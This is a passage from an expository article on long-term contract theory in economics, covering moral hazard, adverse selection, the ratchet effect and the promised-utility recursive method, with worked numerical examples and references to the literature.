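# Promised Utility and the Ratchet Effect in Long-Term Contracts

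## The contracting problem and what changes when it is repeated

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies agreements between parties with different goals and different information. In its basic model, one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, and offers terms that the agent can accept or refuse. The principal and agent might be an employer and a worker, a landowner and a tenant, an insurer and a driver, or a regulator and an electricity company.

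Most such relationships last. Insurers base premiums on past accidents, regulators revise a utility's price cap based on its past costs, and employers promote people on their record. The theory of long-term contracts is about what terms the principal should offer when the two sides will meet again. The answer depends largely on whether the principal can commit today to terms it must honour years later. If it can, it can use promises about the future to motivate the agent; otherwise, the agent has to worry about how the principal will use anything it learns.

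Both cases come from two problems that arise even when employer and worker deal only once. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, trace these problems to conflicting aims and information that only one side has. If either is missing, the employer can specify what it wants done and pay for it.

### Hidden effort

Suppose the worker can choose whether to work hard. Hard work lowers the worker's utility by ψ and raises the probability of a good result from π₀ to π₁ < 1. The employer sees the result but not the effort, a problem economists call hidden effort, or moral hazard. Suppose also that the worker is risk-averse, meaning that the more the worker is paid, the less an extra unit of pay is worth to them, while the employer cares only about average profit.

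An employer who could see effort would pay a flat wage on condition that the worker worked hard, and would carry all the risk of a bad result itself. With effort hidden, the flat wage fails, because the worker collects it either way and saves ψ by slacking. Pay has to depend on the result. If u_good and u_bad are the utilities the worker gets from the pay that follows a good and a bad result, the worker chooses hard work only if

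(π₁ − π₀)(u_good − u_bad) ≥ ψ.

This is the incentive constraint. A participation constraint stands beside it: the expected utility of taking the job and working hard must be at least U₀, what the worker could get elsewhere. The cheapest contract meets both constraints exactly, which gives

u_good = U₀ + ψ + (1 − π₁)ψ/(π₁ − π₀)
u_bad = U₀ + ψ − π₁ψ/(π₁ − π₀).

A made-up example shows the cost of hidden effort. Suppose utility is the square root of pay, hard work lowers utility by 2 and raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8, and the worker's outside utility is 8. If effort is observable, a flat wage of 100 is enough (its square root is 10, less 2 for the effort). If effort is hidden, the utilities from pay after success and failure must differ by 5. The formulas give 11 and 6, so pay is 121 after a success and 36 after a failure, and the average wage bill is 104. The extra 4 only compensates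 the worker for the risk, so the worker is no better off.

An employer who cannot observe effort may give up on hard work altogether, rather than just pay more for it. A worker who takes it easy costs the employer 64, and hard work adds 36 to that if the employer can observe it and 40 if not. If the extra effort is worth 38 on average, the employer will pay for it only when it can be observed.

These problems arise because workers are averse to risk. A worker who did not mind risk could pay the employer a fixed fee and keep whatever the job produced, and would then have every reason to work hard. Consistent with this, Harris and Raviv (1979) found that an employer gains nothing by monitoring a risk-neutral worker. This arrangement works only if the worker can pay the fee even after a bad result. If workers have no savings to lose, the employer must motivate them with bonuses alone, and Laffont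 and Martimort show that this leaves them a surplus the employer would rather not give. When workers are risk-averse, the difficulty is that pay must both allocate risk and reward work, as Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain in *Multi-Task Principal-Agent Analyses*.

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) gives the standard answer to how pay should vary when there are many possible results rather than two. Pay should depart from pure risk-sharing in proportion to how strongly each result suggests that the agent did or did not make the desired effort. A very valuable result therefore earns no bonus if it owes nothing to effort.

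Holmstrom's example is a repairman whose effort determines the average time before a machine breaks down. If the owner could observe effort, the best contract would pay the repairman a flat ¼ for an effort of 1. When effort is hidden, the best contract pays (¼ + x/2)² if the machine runs for a time x. The repairman gets only 1/16 if the machine fails at once, and his pay rises without limit the longer it runs. Effort still falls to ½, and Holmstrom's measure of joint welfare, a weighted sum of the two sides' utilities, drops from ¾ to 9/16.

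Holmstrom points out that an early failure is slightly odd as evidence about effort, because the owner wrote the contract and can work out what a rational repairman will do under it. When the machine fails early, the owner knows that the repairman put in the expected effort and was unlucky. The low pay is a penalty for bad luck, and it motivates only because the repairman could count on it beforehand. Even in a single period, the contract depends on the owner going through with the low pay when it has no further purpose because the work is over.

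### Private information

Now suppose the employer sees everything the worker does, but not how costly the work is. The worker makes q units of output at a cost per unit that is either low, θ_L, or high, θ_H. The worker knows this cost, but the employer knows only the probability ν that it is low. The cost is called the worker's type, and the problem is called private information, or adverse selection. Risk plays no part in it, so the worker can be risk-neutral.

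Suppose the unit cost is 4 for a low-cost worker and 6 for a high-cost worker, and one more unit is worth 16 − q to the employer, where q is output. An employer who knew the worker's type would expand output until the value of one more unit equaled its cost. The employer would buy 12 units from a low-cost worker for 48, or 10 units from a high-cost worker for 60. Each payment exactly covers the worker's costs.

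If the employer does not know the type and puts both offers on the table, everyone takes the second. A low-cost worker can make 10 units for 40, collect 60 and keep 20. That 20 is the cost difference, 2, times the high-cost worker's output, 10. To get a low-cost worker to choose the 12-unit offer instead, the employer has to add the same 20 to the pay that goes with it. This surplus is the information rent:

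rent = (θ_H − θ_L) × (output asked of the high-cost type).

Low-cost workers earn more than their costs because they could pass for high-cost ones. High-cost workers can't gain by imitating anyone, so they earn only enough to cover their costs.

The formula also shows the employer how to pay less. The rent depends on the output of the high-cost type alone, so the employer asks that type for less. At first the cut is nearly free, because the last units from a high-cost worker were worth barely more than they cost, whereas every unit removed takes a full 2 off the rent. The employer goes on cutting until the two effects balance, at the output where

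value of the last unit = θ_H + [ν/(1 − ν)](θ_H − θ_L).

With both types equally likely, output from the high-cost type falls from 10 to 8. The menu becomes 8 units for 48 or 12 units for 64, and the rent drops from 20 to 16. The employer loses 2 of surplus when the worker is high-cost and saves 4 when the worker is low-cost, so it gains 1 on average. Output from the low-cost type stays at 12, since changing it would not reduce the rent. With these numbers, if at least five in six workers are low-cost, the employer does best to offer high-cost workers no contract.

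A menu separates the types if they choose different options from it. A single offer that both types accept pools them. Such an offer does not depend on cost, and the employer learns nothing when it is accepted.

The revelation principle says that whatever an employer can achieve with any scheme, it can also achieve by asking workers for their type and setting terms under which no worker gains by lying. A menu with one line per type therefore does as well as a scheme with several rounds of messages or a longer list of options. To prove this, we work out what each type would do under the more complicated scheme, then promise anyone who reports that type the result they would have reached there. A worker who gained by lying under the simple scheme would also have gained by imitating the other type under the complicated one. Golosov, Tsyvinski and Werquin (2016), in *Recursive Contracts and Endogenously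 Incomplete Markets*, prove a version for relationships that last many periods, in which the agent reports each new piece of information as it arrives. Their proof assumes little beyond a principal that can commit to the whole contract at the start. Without that commitment, a report may have consequences that the principal has not yet chosen, and the simple argument no longer works.

### Discounting, and what a second period adds

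People usually compare present and future payoffs using a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. They multiply a payoff by δ if it arrives one period later, by δ² if it arrives two periods later, and so on. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 100 next year is worth 90 today, and 100 every year forever, starting now, is worth 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000. A δ close to 1 describes patient people or short periods. Most models give both sides the same δ. Laffont and Martimort let δ exceed 1 in two-period models, so that the second period can represent a future much longer than the present.

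In a repeated contract, the employer can motivate the worker with future terms as well as current wages. The worker in the hidden-effort example needed a gap of 5 units of utility between success and failure. Part of that gap can now come from better terms next year after a success and worse ones after a failure. This works even if one year's result doesn't help predict the next year's.

Repetition also lets the employer use what it learns about a worker. When a worker picks the 12-unit option, the employer learns that this worker's costs are low. In a single period the knowledge comes too late to matter, because the worker delivers the output, takes the pay and leaves. If the worker is back next year with the same costs, the employer can act on it. How useful the information is depends on how long types last. The employer has to learn a fixed type only once, but this year's type is no guide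 to next year's if types are redrawn at random every year. Types that change slowly, as a worker's ability does with experience, fall in between.

### Three kinds of commitment

Suppose the employer offers the menu above in each of two years, the worker's costs do not change, and the worker's first-year choice reveals them. Whether the employer may then act on what it has learned depends on what the contract can bind it to.

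Under full commitment, the employer can bind itself at the start to every later term, so the second year follows the contract regardless of what the employer has learned. A low-cost worker still collects a rent of 16, and a high-cost worker still makes 8 units, even though both sides now know that 10 would be better. Because the employer's promises are fully reliable, this regime supports the method of promised utility, which summarizes a worker's whole history as the utility the employer still owes.

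A long-term contract open to renegotiation stays in force unless both parties agree to replace it. The low-cost worker keeps the rent, having no reason to agree to give it up. But the high-cost worker's output can now be raised from 8 units. The employer can propose 10 units for 60, which leaves the worker no worse off and gains the employer 2. This change weakens the incentive to be honest in the first year. A low-cost worker was only just willing to be honest, and posing as high-cost is now more attractive because it leads to 10 units next year instead of 8. *Adverse selection and renegotiation in procurement* (Laffont and Tirole, 1990) analyzes this regime for two periods and compares it with the other two.

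With short-term contracts, the employer can bind itself only for the current period. Next year it may offer whatever terms it likes, and the worker may accept or quit. A worker it knows to be low-cost will then get 48 for 12 units and no longer earn any rent. Workers who expect this have a reason to hide low costs or hold back effort, which is the ratchet effect.

Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, give two reasons why an employer or a regulator might use short-term contracts even though they invite concealment. First, the principal sometimes changes, and one government cannot bind the next. Second, in private dealings, contracts are costly to write and the future is hard to describe, so one party keeps discretion over later terms and can use what the other has revealed. The second reason seems to fit employment well, since few firms could specify today the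 tasks and technology they will have in five years.

Real jobs do not fit neatly into any of the three regimes. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2016), in *Continuing Contracts*, observe that the standard employment contract usually rolls over and is neither long-term nor short-term. They argue that the parties revise it with some regard for fairness and good faith, using the old terms as a reference point. The employer can legally cut a good worker's rate next year but may find it awkward.

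## How a promised utility replaces the history of the relationship

An employer that can commit to a long contract can make this year's pay depend on every result since the job began, which leaves too many possible contracts to compare easily. Suppose the worker chooses an effort a each year, which lowers the worker's utility by ψ(a), and output is then y with probability π(y|a). The employer sees output but never effort. For each year, a contract sets the effort the employer wants, which can depend on all earlier outputs, and the worker's pay, which can also depend on that year's output. We measure pay by the utility u it gives the worker, and write C(u) for the money the employer must spend to provide it. If utility is the square root of pay, C(u) = u².

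The employer looks for the contract that maximizes expected discounted profit,

E[ Σₜ δ^(t−1) (yₜ − C(uₜ)) ],

on two conditions. A worker who obeys must expect a discounted utility of w₀, the figure the two sides settled on at the start. And no other plan of effort may give the worker more than w₀.

Written this way, the problem is too large to solve for all but the shortest contracts. Suppose each year has two possible results and two effort levels. A ten-year contract then needs 2,046 pay levels, one for each possible history of results at the end of a year. The worker chooses an effort level for each of the 1,023 possible histories at the start of a year, and a plan specifies all of these choices. There are 2¹⁰²³ plans, a number with 308 digits, and the employer must ensure that none of them is better for the worker than following the recommended one. A twenty-year contract needs more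 than two million pay levels.

In *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting*, Spear and Srivastava (1987) found that the employer doesn't need a record of the relationship if it keeps track of how much utility it still owes the worker.

### One number in place of the record

The worker's promised utility, w, is what the worker can expect from the contract from the start of a given year onward, counting pay, the disutility of effort and discounting, if the worker does as the employer asks. The employer provides part of w through that year's pay, u(y), and the rest through a new promise for later years, w′(y). Both can depend on the year's output, y.

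The employer's books have to balance, so the pay and the new promises must be worth w on average:

w = Σ_y π(y|a)[u(y) + δw′(y)] − ψ(a).

This is the promise-keeping constraint. The worker must also prefer the effort a to any other effort â:

Σ_y π(y|a)[u(y) + δw′(y)] − ψ(a) ≥ Σ_y π(y|â)[u(y) + δw′(y)] − ψ(â).

This incentive constraint is the same as in the single-period job, except that u(y) + δw′(y) replaces u(y), because the worker cares only about the sum.

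Now let V(w) be the largest expected profit the employer can make from here on if it owes the worker w. The employer picks an effort, a pay level for each output and a new promise for each output, so as to reach

V(w) = max Σ_y π(y|a)[y − C(u(y)) + δV(w′(y))],

subject to the two constraints. Economists call an equation like this, with the same unknown function on both sides, a Bellman equation. With two possible results, the employer has only five things to choose for each w: one effort, two pay levels and two promises. Once it has solved the equation, running the contract is bookkeeping. It looks up the terms for the current w, pays according to the result, replaces w with w′(y) and forgets y.

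A contract never needs to treat two histories differently if they leave the worker with the same promised utility. Suppose the employer promises a worker a utility of 20 both after a success followed by a failure and after a failure followed by a success, but the contract continues differently in the two cases. One continuation must be at least as profitable as the other, and the employer can use it in both cases. The worker's incentives in earlier years do not change, because they depended only on the future being worth 20. Incentives in later years also hold, because the worker was already willing to follow the continuation that the employer copied.

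The argument works only if a worker who slacked last year values the rest of the contract the same way as one who worked, which requires that effort affect only the current year's output. Consider a driver who can skip maintenance on a truck. Skipping it also makes breakdowns more likely next year, so a negligent driver and a careful one would value the same future contract differently, and the employer can't tell which one it has. The figure w is the contract's value to the careful driver only. Golosov and colleagues point out that a worker who has deviated once in such a job may then prefer to keep deviating. The employer can still avoid keeping the full record, but it has to track a list of promises instead of one, as it does when workers have private information that persists.

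The employer must also be able to borrow and lend at an interest rate that matches δ. If it had to pay wages out of the current year's revenue, its bank balance would matter too, and w alone would not be enough.

Lambert, in slides also titled *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting*, presents the 1987 result as four functions of the promise: the effort, the pay, the next promise and the employer's profit. Spear and Srivastava learned more about these functions by adding assumptions. The employer is risk-neutral and discounts at the worker's rate, and higher output is always better evidence of effort. They also assumed that the employer need only rule out small changes in effort, which is convenient but can fail, since a worker with no reason to work slightly less may still gain by not working at all. Under these assumptions the best pay satisfies

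C′(u(y)) = λ(w) + μ(w) × [πₐ(y|a)/π(y|a)],

where πₐ(y|a) is the rate at which the probability of y rises with effort. The left side is the cost to the employer of one more unit of utility after the result y. The bracket is positive for results that point to hard work and negative for results that point to slacking. It is Holmstrom's single-period rule again, with coefficients that now depend on what the employer owes.

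The next promise follows the same pattern, rising with output as pay does. At the output where the bracket is zero, the result is no evidence either way, and the promise does not change. The employer sets pay and the promise so that another unit of utility costs the same in either form, or C′(u(y)) = −V′(w′(y)). This condition leads to the inverse Euler equation for how pay moves over time.

### Checking one year at a time

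The incentive constraint in the Bellman equation only deters the worker from slacking this year and then complying with the contract in every later year. The original problem required the contract to deter every possible plan, including those in which the worker slacks in year two and then works in year three if year two went badly.

In a job that ends, the weaker requirement is enough. Any plan that involves slacking has a last year in which the worker slacks. Because the worker obeys from the following year on, this last lapse is a one-year deviation, and the constraint for that year ensures that the worker does at least as well by obeying instead. The same argument then removes the last lapse that remains, and so on back to the first year, so full obedience does at least as well as the original plan. Golosov and colleagues give this proof for workers who report private information rather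 than choose effort, but the steps are the same. With the weaker requirement, the employer in the ten-year job has 1,023 comparisons to check.

In an open-ended job, the worker's plan might have no last lapse. If utility has a floor and a ceiling, the worker still cannot gain from such a plan. Whatever the worker could gain after year T is worth at most δᵀ times a fixed number today, which shrinks towards zero as T grows. So if the worker gained by slacking forever, they would also gain by slacking until some distant date and then stopping, and we have just ruled that out.

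Without those limits, the method can fail. Suppose δ = 0.8 and the employer owes utility of 10 to a worker from whom it wants no effort. It gives the worker zero utility this year and promises 12.5 from next year on. Since 0.8 × 12.5 = 10, the promise-keeping constraint holds. Next year it again gives nothing and promises 15.625. If it continues this way, the constraint holds every year but the worker never gets anything. If utility had a ceiling, the promises would soon exceed it, and the employer would have to start paying. Penalties can fail in the same way. An employer that keeps adding interest to a penalty but never imposes it can satisfy every yearly incentive constraint, even though a worker who slacks forever loses nothing.

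Golosov and colleagues state two conditions that exclude these schemes. The discounted promise δᵗwₜ must tend to zero on average for an obedient worker, and it must not settle below zero for a worker who follows any pattern of deviation. Economists usually solve the Bellman equation and then check these conditions. The check is easy with logarithmic utility in Golosov and colleagues' model of private shocks, because the best contract changes the promise each year by an amount that depends on the shock but not on the current promise. After t years the promise has moved by at most t times the largest step, and δᵗ shrinks faster than t grows, so the discounted promise tends to zero.

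### A two-year example

The gain is easiest to see in a two-year job with no discounting. Each year, effort reduces the worker's utility by 1 unit and raises the probability of success from 1/4 to 3/4. Giving the worker u units of utility costs the employer u². The employer wants effort in both years and has promised the worker a total of 4 units of utility.

We start with the second year and some promise w. There is no later year, so pay must do all the work. Effort raises the chance of success by 1/2 and costs 1, so utility from pay must be 2 higher after a success than after a failure. To deliver w after the cost of effort, average utility from pay must be w + 1. Both requirements together give w + 1.5 after a success and w − 0.5 after a failure, and the expected cost is

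K(w) = ¾(w + 1.5)² + ¼(w − 0.5)² = (w + 1)² + 0.75.

The (w + 1)² is what a flat wage would cost if the employer could see effort. The 0.75 compensates the worker for risk.

In the first year, pay plus promise must again be 2 higher after a success than after a failure, and must average 5 so that 4 is left after the cost of effort. The totals are therefore 5.5 after a success and 3.5 after a failure. The employer divides each total between pay now, u, and a promise for next year, w, to minimize u² + (w + 1)² + 0.75. Since u + w is fixed, the cheapest division makes u equal to w + 1. After a success the worker gets 3.25 now and a promise of 2.25. After a failure the worker gets 2.25 now and a promise of 1.25.

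The best contract without memory would use the same one-year contract twice, with a promise of 2 each time. The table compares the worker's utility from pay under the two contracts.

| Results in years 1 and 2 | Year 1, with memory | Year 2, with memory | Year 1, no memory | Year 2, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 3.25 | 3.75 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Success, failure | 3.25 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
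| Failure, success | 2.25 | 2.75 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Failure, failure | 2.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A second-year success is worth more to a worker who also succeeded in the first year, even though the first result carries no information about the second.

With memory, the second-year contract costs 11.3125 on average after a first-year success and 5.8125 after a failure. Adding first-year pay, the expected cost of the whole job is

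¾(3.25² + 11.3125) + ¼(2.25² + 5.8125) = 19.125.

Without memory, the employer expects to pay 2 × 9.75 = 19.5 over the two years. If it could see effort, it would pay 18, so memory removes a quarter of the extra cost of hidden effort, reducing it from 1.5 to 1.125. The saving comes entirely from the first year's incentives. With memory, the employer can replace a gap of 2 in a single year with a gap of 1 in each of the two years. Because the cost of risk rises with the square of the gap, the two small gaps together cost half as much as the large one. The employer can't spread out the second year's reward in the same way because there is no later year.

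The example also confirms the one-year check. A worker who slacks in both years expects ¼ × 3.25 + ¾ × 2.25 = 2.5 from first-year pay. Slacking in the second year yields 2.25 after a first-year success and 1.25 after a failure, the same amounts promised to someone who works. These average 1.5 because the slacker succeeds only a quarter of the time. The total is 4, the same as for full obedience. The three constraints we imposed, one for the first year and one for each possible start to the second, were enough to ensure that none of the seven ways of disobeying is better than obeying.

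The saving depends on full commitment. After a success, the employer faces a second-year bill of 11.3125, and because the first year's work is already done, it would rather owe the worker less than the promised 2.25.

### Finding the promises an employer can keep

An employer can keep a promise of future utility only if some contract delivers that utility and still motivates the worker. If next year's promise is too low or too high, there may be no such contract. So we need to find the set of promises the employer can keep before solving the Bellman equation. The definition of this set is circular, because an employer can keep a promise only if it can also keep the promises that follow from it.

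*Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1990) deals with this circularity in games where players see only noisy signs of each other's actions. Its central idea is the self-generating set, a set of payoffs in which players can reach each payoff through some action today followed by payoffs from the same set. Every payoff in a bounded self-generating set is achievable, because we can apply the definition again next year and every year after. The set of all achievable payoffs is the largest such set.

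To find the set of promises the employer can deliver, we start with a set that is certainly too large. We keep only the promises that the employer could deliver this year if it could make any promise in that set for next year. We repeat this with the smaller set that remains until the set stops shrinking.

In an open-ended version of the example above, suppose δ = 0.5, pay provides between 0 and 4 units of utility a year, and the employer insists on effort every year. Paying nothing forever would give the worker −1 a year, or −2 in total. Paying the maximum forever would give 3 a year, or 6 in total. No promise outside the range from −2 to 6 is possible, so that range is the starting set.

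Suppose the current range runs from L to H. The worst the employer can do after a failure is to pay nothing and promise L, which is worth 0.5L. A success must be worth 2 more, so with effort the worker gets at least 0.5L + ¾ × 2 − 1 = 0.5L + 0.5. At the other end, the best the employer can do after a success is 4 + 0.5H, and a failure must be worth 2 less, so the worker gets at most 2.5 + 0.5H. Applying these formulas again and again gives

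−2 to 6, then −0.5 to 5.5, then 0.25 to 5.25, then 0.625 to 5.125,

and the range closes in on 1 to 5. The employer can't hold the worker below 1 because pay has a floor. It has to motivate with rewards, and these leave the worker a surplus of 0.5 a year, the same kind of surplus that a single-period worker with no savings enjoys. It can't promise more than 5 because a worker on top pay after every result would have no reason to work.

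In this example we could have guessed the two ends, since the set is just an interval. The procedure is much more useful when the employer must track several promises at once. Golosov and colleagues prove that it also works in that case if utility is bounded, with sets that shrink at every step towards exactly the promises the employer can keep. Abreu and colleagues also found what they call a "bang-bang" property, which greatly reduces the number of cases to examine because the search for the best arrangements can focus on future payoffs at the extremes of the set.

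### Lotteries and linear programming

The Bellman equation can also be hard to solve on a computer because the contracts that satisfy the incentive constraints may not form a convex set, which means that the average of two such contracts may violate the constraints. For example, if one contract gets a worker to make a small effort and another gets a large effort, the average of their pay schedules might not motivate any effort in between. Standard search methods can then settle on a contract that is better than similar contracts but far from the best.

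Phelan and Townsend (1991) avoided this by letting the employer use lotteries. The employer draws one of the two contracts at random and tells the worker which one applies, and the worker then has an incentive to follow it. In a large workforce, the probabilities are also the shares of workers under each contract, so the lotteries add no overall risk for the employer.

Lotteries also turn the problem into a linear program, which computers can solve quickly and reliably even when it is large. If efforts, outputs, pay levels and promises are limited to finite lists, the unknowns are the probabilities Π(a, y, c, w′) that the employer asks for effort a, output is y, the worker receives pay c and next year's promise is w′. Expected profit and the worker's expected utility are both weighted sums of these probabilities. The incentive constraint is linear too. When a worker who was asked for a chooses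 â instead, the probability of each output is multiplied by the known ratio π(y|â)/π(y|a), so the payoff from disobeying is also a weighted sum of the same unknowns.

The function V still appears on both sides of the equation, so the usual method is iteration. A computer starts with a guess for V, solves one linear program for each possible promise w, and uses the resulting profits as the next guess. If utility is bounded, each round reduces the largest error to at most δ times its previous size, so the guesses converge on the true V from any reasonable starting point.

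QuantEcon's online lecture *Repeated Moral Hazard* works through Phelan and Townsend's calculation with computer code. The worker chooses among four effort levels from 0 to 0.6, output is 1 or 2, and pay takes one of 81 values between 0 and 2.25. The chance of high output rises from 10 percent with no effort to 75 percent with the most effort. With 100 possible promises, each linear program would contain 64,800 unknown probabilities. The code therefore splits the year in two, so that one program handles effort and output and another divides the reward between pay and future promise. The larger program then has only 8,100 unknowns, and the whole calculation takes about eleven seconds.

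At δ = 0.8, the lowest utility the employer can promise in this model is 10. A worker who makes no effort and gets no pay still has 2 units of utility a year, which adds up to 10 after discounting, and the employer can't prevent the worker from choosing this. If the employer could observe and dictate effort, it could lower the promise to about 6.3.

Between the extremes, the employer earns more from the contract with memory than from repeating the best one-year contract, though less than it would if it could see effort. The worker also puts in more effort, except near the bottom of the range. At a promise of exactly 10, the only possible contract is no pay and no effort, because the employer has no room left to punish a failure. Pay varies less with output than in the one-year contract, which QuantEcon attributes to the employer having moved much of the reward and punishment into promises.

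### Keeping a running weight instead of a promise

A promise constrains what the employer may do later, so a Lagrange multiplier can also keep track of it. The multiplier measures how much better the employer could do if the constraint were one unit looser. Marcet and Marimon, in work they first circulated in 1994 and published in 2019, proposed recording accumulated multipliers instead of the utility owed.

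The two-year example shows how the two records match up. At the start, promising the worker one more unit of utility would cost the employer 6. The employer would therefore choose the same contract if, instead of having to deliver exactly 4, it minimized its cost minus 6 times the worker's utility. After the first year, this weight rises to 6.5 if the worker succeeded and falls to 4.5 if the worker failed. In the second year, an employer that minimizes cost minus 6.5 times the worker's utility sets average utility from pay at 6.5/2 = 3.25. Subtracting 1 for effort leaves the worker with 2.25, which is the promise that follows a success. The weight of 4.5 likewise gives the promise of 1.25 that follows a failure. The changes of +0.5 and −1.5 come from the multiplier on the first year's incentive constraint, so the weight is a running total of the adjustments from past constraints.

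Any weight gives the employer a well-defined problem, so the employer doesn't have to work out the set of deliverable promises beforehand. This matters when the set has many dimensions. Multipliers can also handle constraints that do not fit into a promise. For example, Golosov and colleagues consider a planner who can't borrow, so total pay must stay within a fixed budget every year. They put a multiplier on each year's budget constraint and then solve the remaining problem using promised utility.

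In an earlier version of their paper, Marcet and Marimon (2009) listed uses for their theory in models of business cycles with possible default, social insurance, and fiscal and monetary policy. They limited that version to settings in which everyone has the same information, and left private information to a later paper. A typical constraint in these settings is that one side must not want to walk away. When an outside offer tempts a worker to leave, the worker's weight rises just enough to keep them, and their pay stays at the new, higher level until a better offer comes.

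The method relies on convexity, though. *Recursive contracts in non-convex environments* (Shen, Kübler and Zhou, 2026) gives a small example of what goes wrong without it. An employer pays c₁ this year and c₂ next year, each between 0 and 1, to a worker who enjoys risk and values pay of c at c². The worker discounts next year by a factor of δ = 0.95 and will accept the contract only if it is worth at least 0.8. If lotteries are not allowed, the employer's best contract pays √0.8, about 0.894, this year and nothing next year.

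No weight λ leads the employer to pay 0.894. An employer that minimizes c₁ − λc₁² will choose 0 if λ is below 1 and the maximum of 1 if λ is above 1. When λ is exactly 1, the two payments are equally good for the employer, but 0 gives the worker too little and 1 gives too much. A lottery that pays 1 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise gives the worker exactly 0.8, and it costs 0.8 on average instead of 0.894. The multiplier method therefore gives the right answer here only if lotteries are allowed.

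Shen and colleagues prove this in general and show that the timing of the draw matters. In the lottery just described, a worker who draws nothing this year also gets nothing next year, and would rather have refused the contract. That lottery therefore works only if workers commit before the draw, an arrangement the paper calls an ex-ante lottery. In an ex-post lottery, workers act after seeing this year's draw and are uncertain only about later ones. In the example, the employer would then pay nothing this year and 1 next year with probability 0.8/0.95, at an average cost of about 0.842.

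Solving for the multiplier first, and letting the employer's current action respond to it, gives the value with ex-ante lotteries. Solving for the action first gives the value with ex-post lotteries. In convex problems with a saddle point, the order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues consider ex-post lotteries more meaningful in economics. In a model of tax policy, they find that ex-ante lotteries can violate the household's budget constraint in some draws.

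Computing the value of the best contract does not identify the contract itself, because several actions can tie at the right multiplier, as 0 and 1 do here. Shen and colleagues return to promised utility to find the right mixture of these actions. Their algorithm uses multipliers to compute the value, then follows the contract forward year by year, tracking what the employer owes and choosing each lottery to deliver that amount. It does not need to compute the full set of promises the employer could keep.

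## What the optimal hidden-effort contract does over time

In the two-year example, a worker who succeeded in the first year was also better off in the second, because spreading the reward over both years cost the employer less. *Repeated Moral Hazard* (Rogerson 1985) showed that this holds generally and found an exact rule for how pay should change from one year to the next. The rule implies that a worker on the best contract would like to save some of this year's pay, which the employer has to prevent.

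### How pay moves from year to year

After a given first-year result, such as a success, the employer could change the best contract by lowering the worker's utility from first-year pay by a small amount ε and raising the utility from second-year pay by ε/δ, whatever the second-year result. After discounting, the two changes cancel, so the worker's total utility following each first-year result stays the same. The gap in utility between success and failure in the second year is also unchanged. The worker therefore has the same reasons to accept the job and to work hard.

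Let m be the worker's marginal utility, the utility gained from one more unit of pay. An extra unit of utility then costs the employer 1/m. The change saves the employer ε/m₁ this year and adds an expected cost next year that is worth ε × E[1/m₂] today. If these amounts differed, the employer could save money by moving utility in one direction or the other. Under the best contract they must be equal:

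1/m₁ = E[1/m₂ | first-year result].

This is the inverse Euler equation. Georgiadis uses it in the lecture notes *Module 9* to show why the contract needs memory. If second-year pay did not depend on the first-year result, the right side of the equation would be the same after a success as after a failure. First-year pay would then be the same too, and the worker would have no reason to work in the first year.

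In the example, utility is the square root of pay, so 1/m is twice the utility from pay. After a first-year success, the utility from first-year pay is 3.25, so 1/m is 6.5. In the second year, that utility is 3.75 with probability ¾ and 1.75 with probability ¼, so 1/m is either 7.5 or 3.5, and its average is again 6.5. After a first-year failure, 1/m in the first year and its average in the second are both 4.5. The values of 1/m are also the weights that the multiplier method put on the worker's utility.

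The equation fixes the average of 1/m, but average pay can still rise or fall. With logarithmic utility 1/m is pay itself, so average pay stays level. With square-root utility average pay rises, and the worker who succeeds gets 10.56 in the first year and 11.31 on average in the second. Whether average pay rises or falls depends on how the worker's risk aversion compares with their prudence, which measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes a person save. *Prevention incentives in long term insurance contracts* gives the condition for an insurer whose client can reduce the risk of a loss. If prudence is more than twice risk aversion, the client should pay a higher premium in the first period, and premiums in the second should differ more between clients.

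Hopenhayn and Jarque find that the equation also holds when the worker takes a single hidden action at the start that affects productivity in all later years, instead of making a new effort each year. In the two-year example, second-year pay varies by 11 after a first-year success and by only 7 after a failure, so better-paid workers bear more risk. With one lasting action and square-root utility, however, Hopenhayn and Jarque find that better-paid workers bear less risk.

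Memory can also arise when the worker doesn't mind risk but has no savings to lose, and so earns a surplus from second-year bonuses. *Repeated moral hazard and contracts with memory* shows that the employer can use this surplus to motivate effort in both years, by offering stronger second-year incentives after a first-year success than after a failure, so second-year effort is higher after a success. If the two sides can renegotiate, the employer may prefer a less profitable project, because the threat to accept little effort after a failure is hard to believe when effort is very valuable.

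### The worker's wish to save

People who can save freely do so until an extra unit of pay is worth as much to them this year as they expect it to be worth next year. The inverse Euler equation rules this out whenever next year's pay is uncertain. If m is the worth of that extra unit, the equation sets 1/m this year equal to the expected value of 1/m next year. The average of 1/m is larger than 1 divided by the average of m when m varies, so m is lower this year than its expected value next year.

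After a first-year success in the example, the worker's marginal utility is 1/6.5, or 0.154. Next year it will be 0.133 after another success and 0.286 after a failure, which averages 0.171. The worker would therefore gain by saving, even with no interest and with pay due to rise on average, because extra money would be much more useful after a failure. The difference is larger after a first-year failure, when marginal utility is 0.222 and next year's average is 0.303. Georgiadis explains that the employer gains from keeping the worker's savings low, because a worker with little saved cares more about next year's bonus.

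Now suppose the worker can save in secret. After a first-year success, pay is 10.5625 now, and 14.0625 or 3.0625 next year. A worker who goes on working and saves the best amount, about 0.84, gains less than 0.01 units of utility. But one who saves 3 and then slacks gets

√7.5625 + ¼√17.0625 + ¾√6.0625 ≈ 5.63,

compared with 5.5 from obeying. That gain is about eighteen times larger. Slacking without saving would have gained nothing, because the contract made the worker exactly indifferent between working and slacking. Savings soften the blow of a failure, and slackers fail more often, so saving and slacking go together.

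*Dynamic Moral Hazard*, a set of MIT lecture notes, shows that even when a contract makes the obedient worker indifferent to saving, a worker who plans to slack will still want to save more. To prevent this, the employer has to reward success by more than the effort alone would require, which puts more risk on the worker.

Promised utility no longer summarizes the history in this case because, as with the driver who may have skipped maintenance, the employer can't tell how much the worker values the rest of the contract. A full record would have to list the contract's value to the worker at every possible level of savings. Economists often track just one extra number, the marginal utility the worker expects next year, and require that the worker can't gain by saving a little more or less. This makes the problem manageable but can miss plans like the one above, which combine a large change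 in saving with a change in effort, so they have to check the solution against such plans afterwards.

### When a long-term contract is needed

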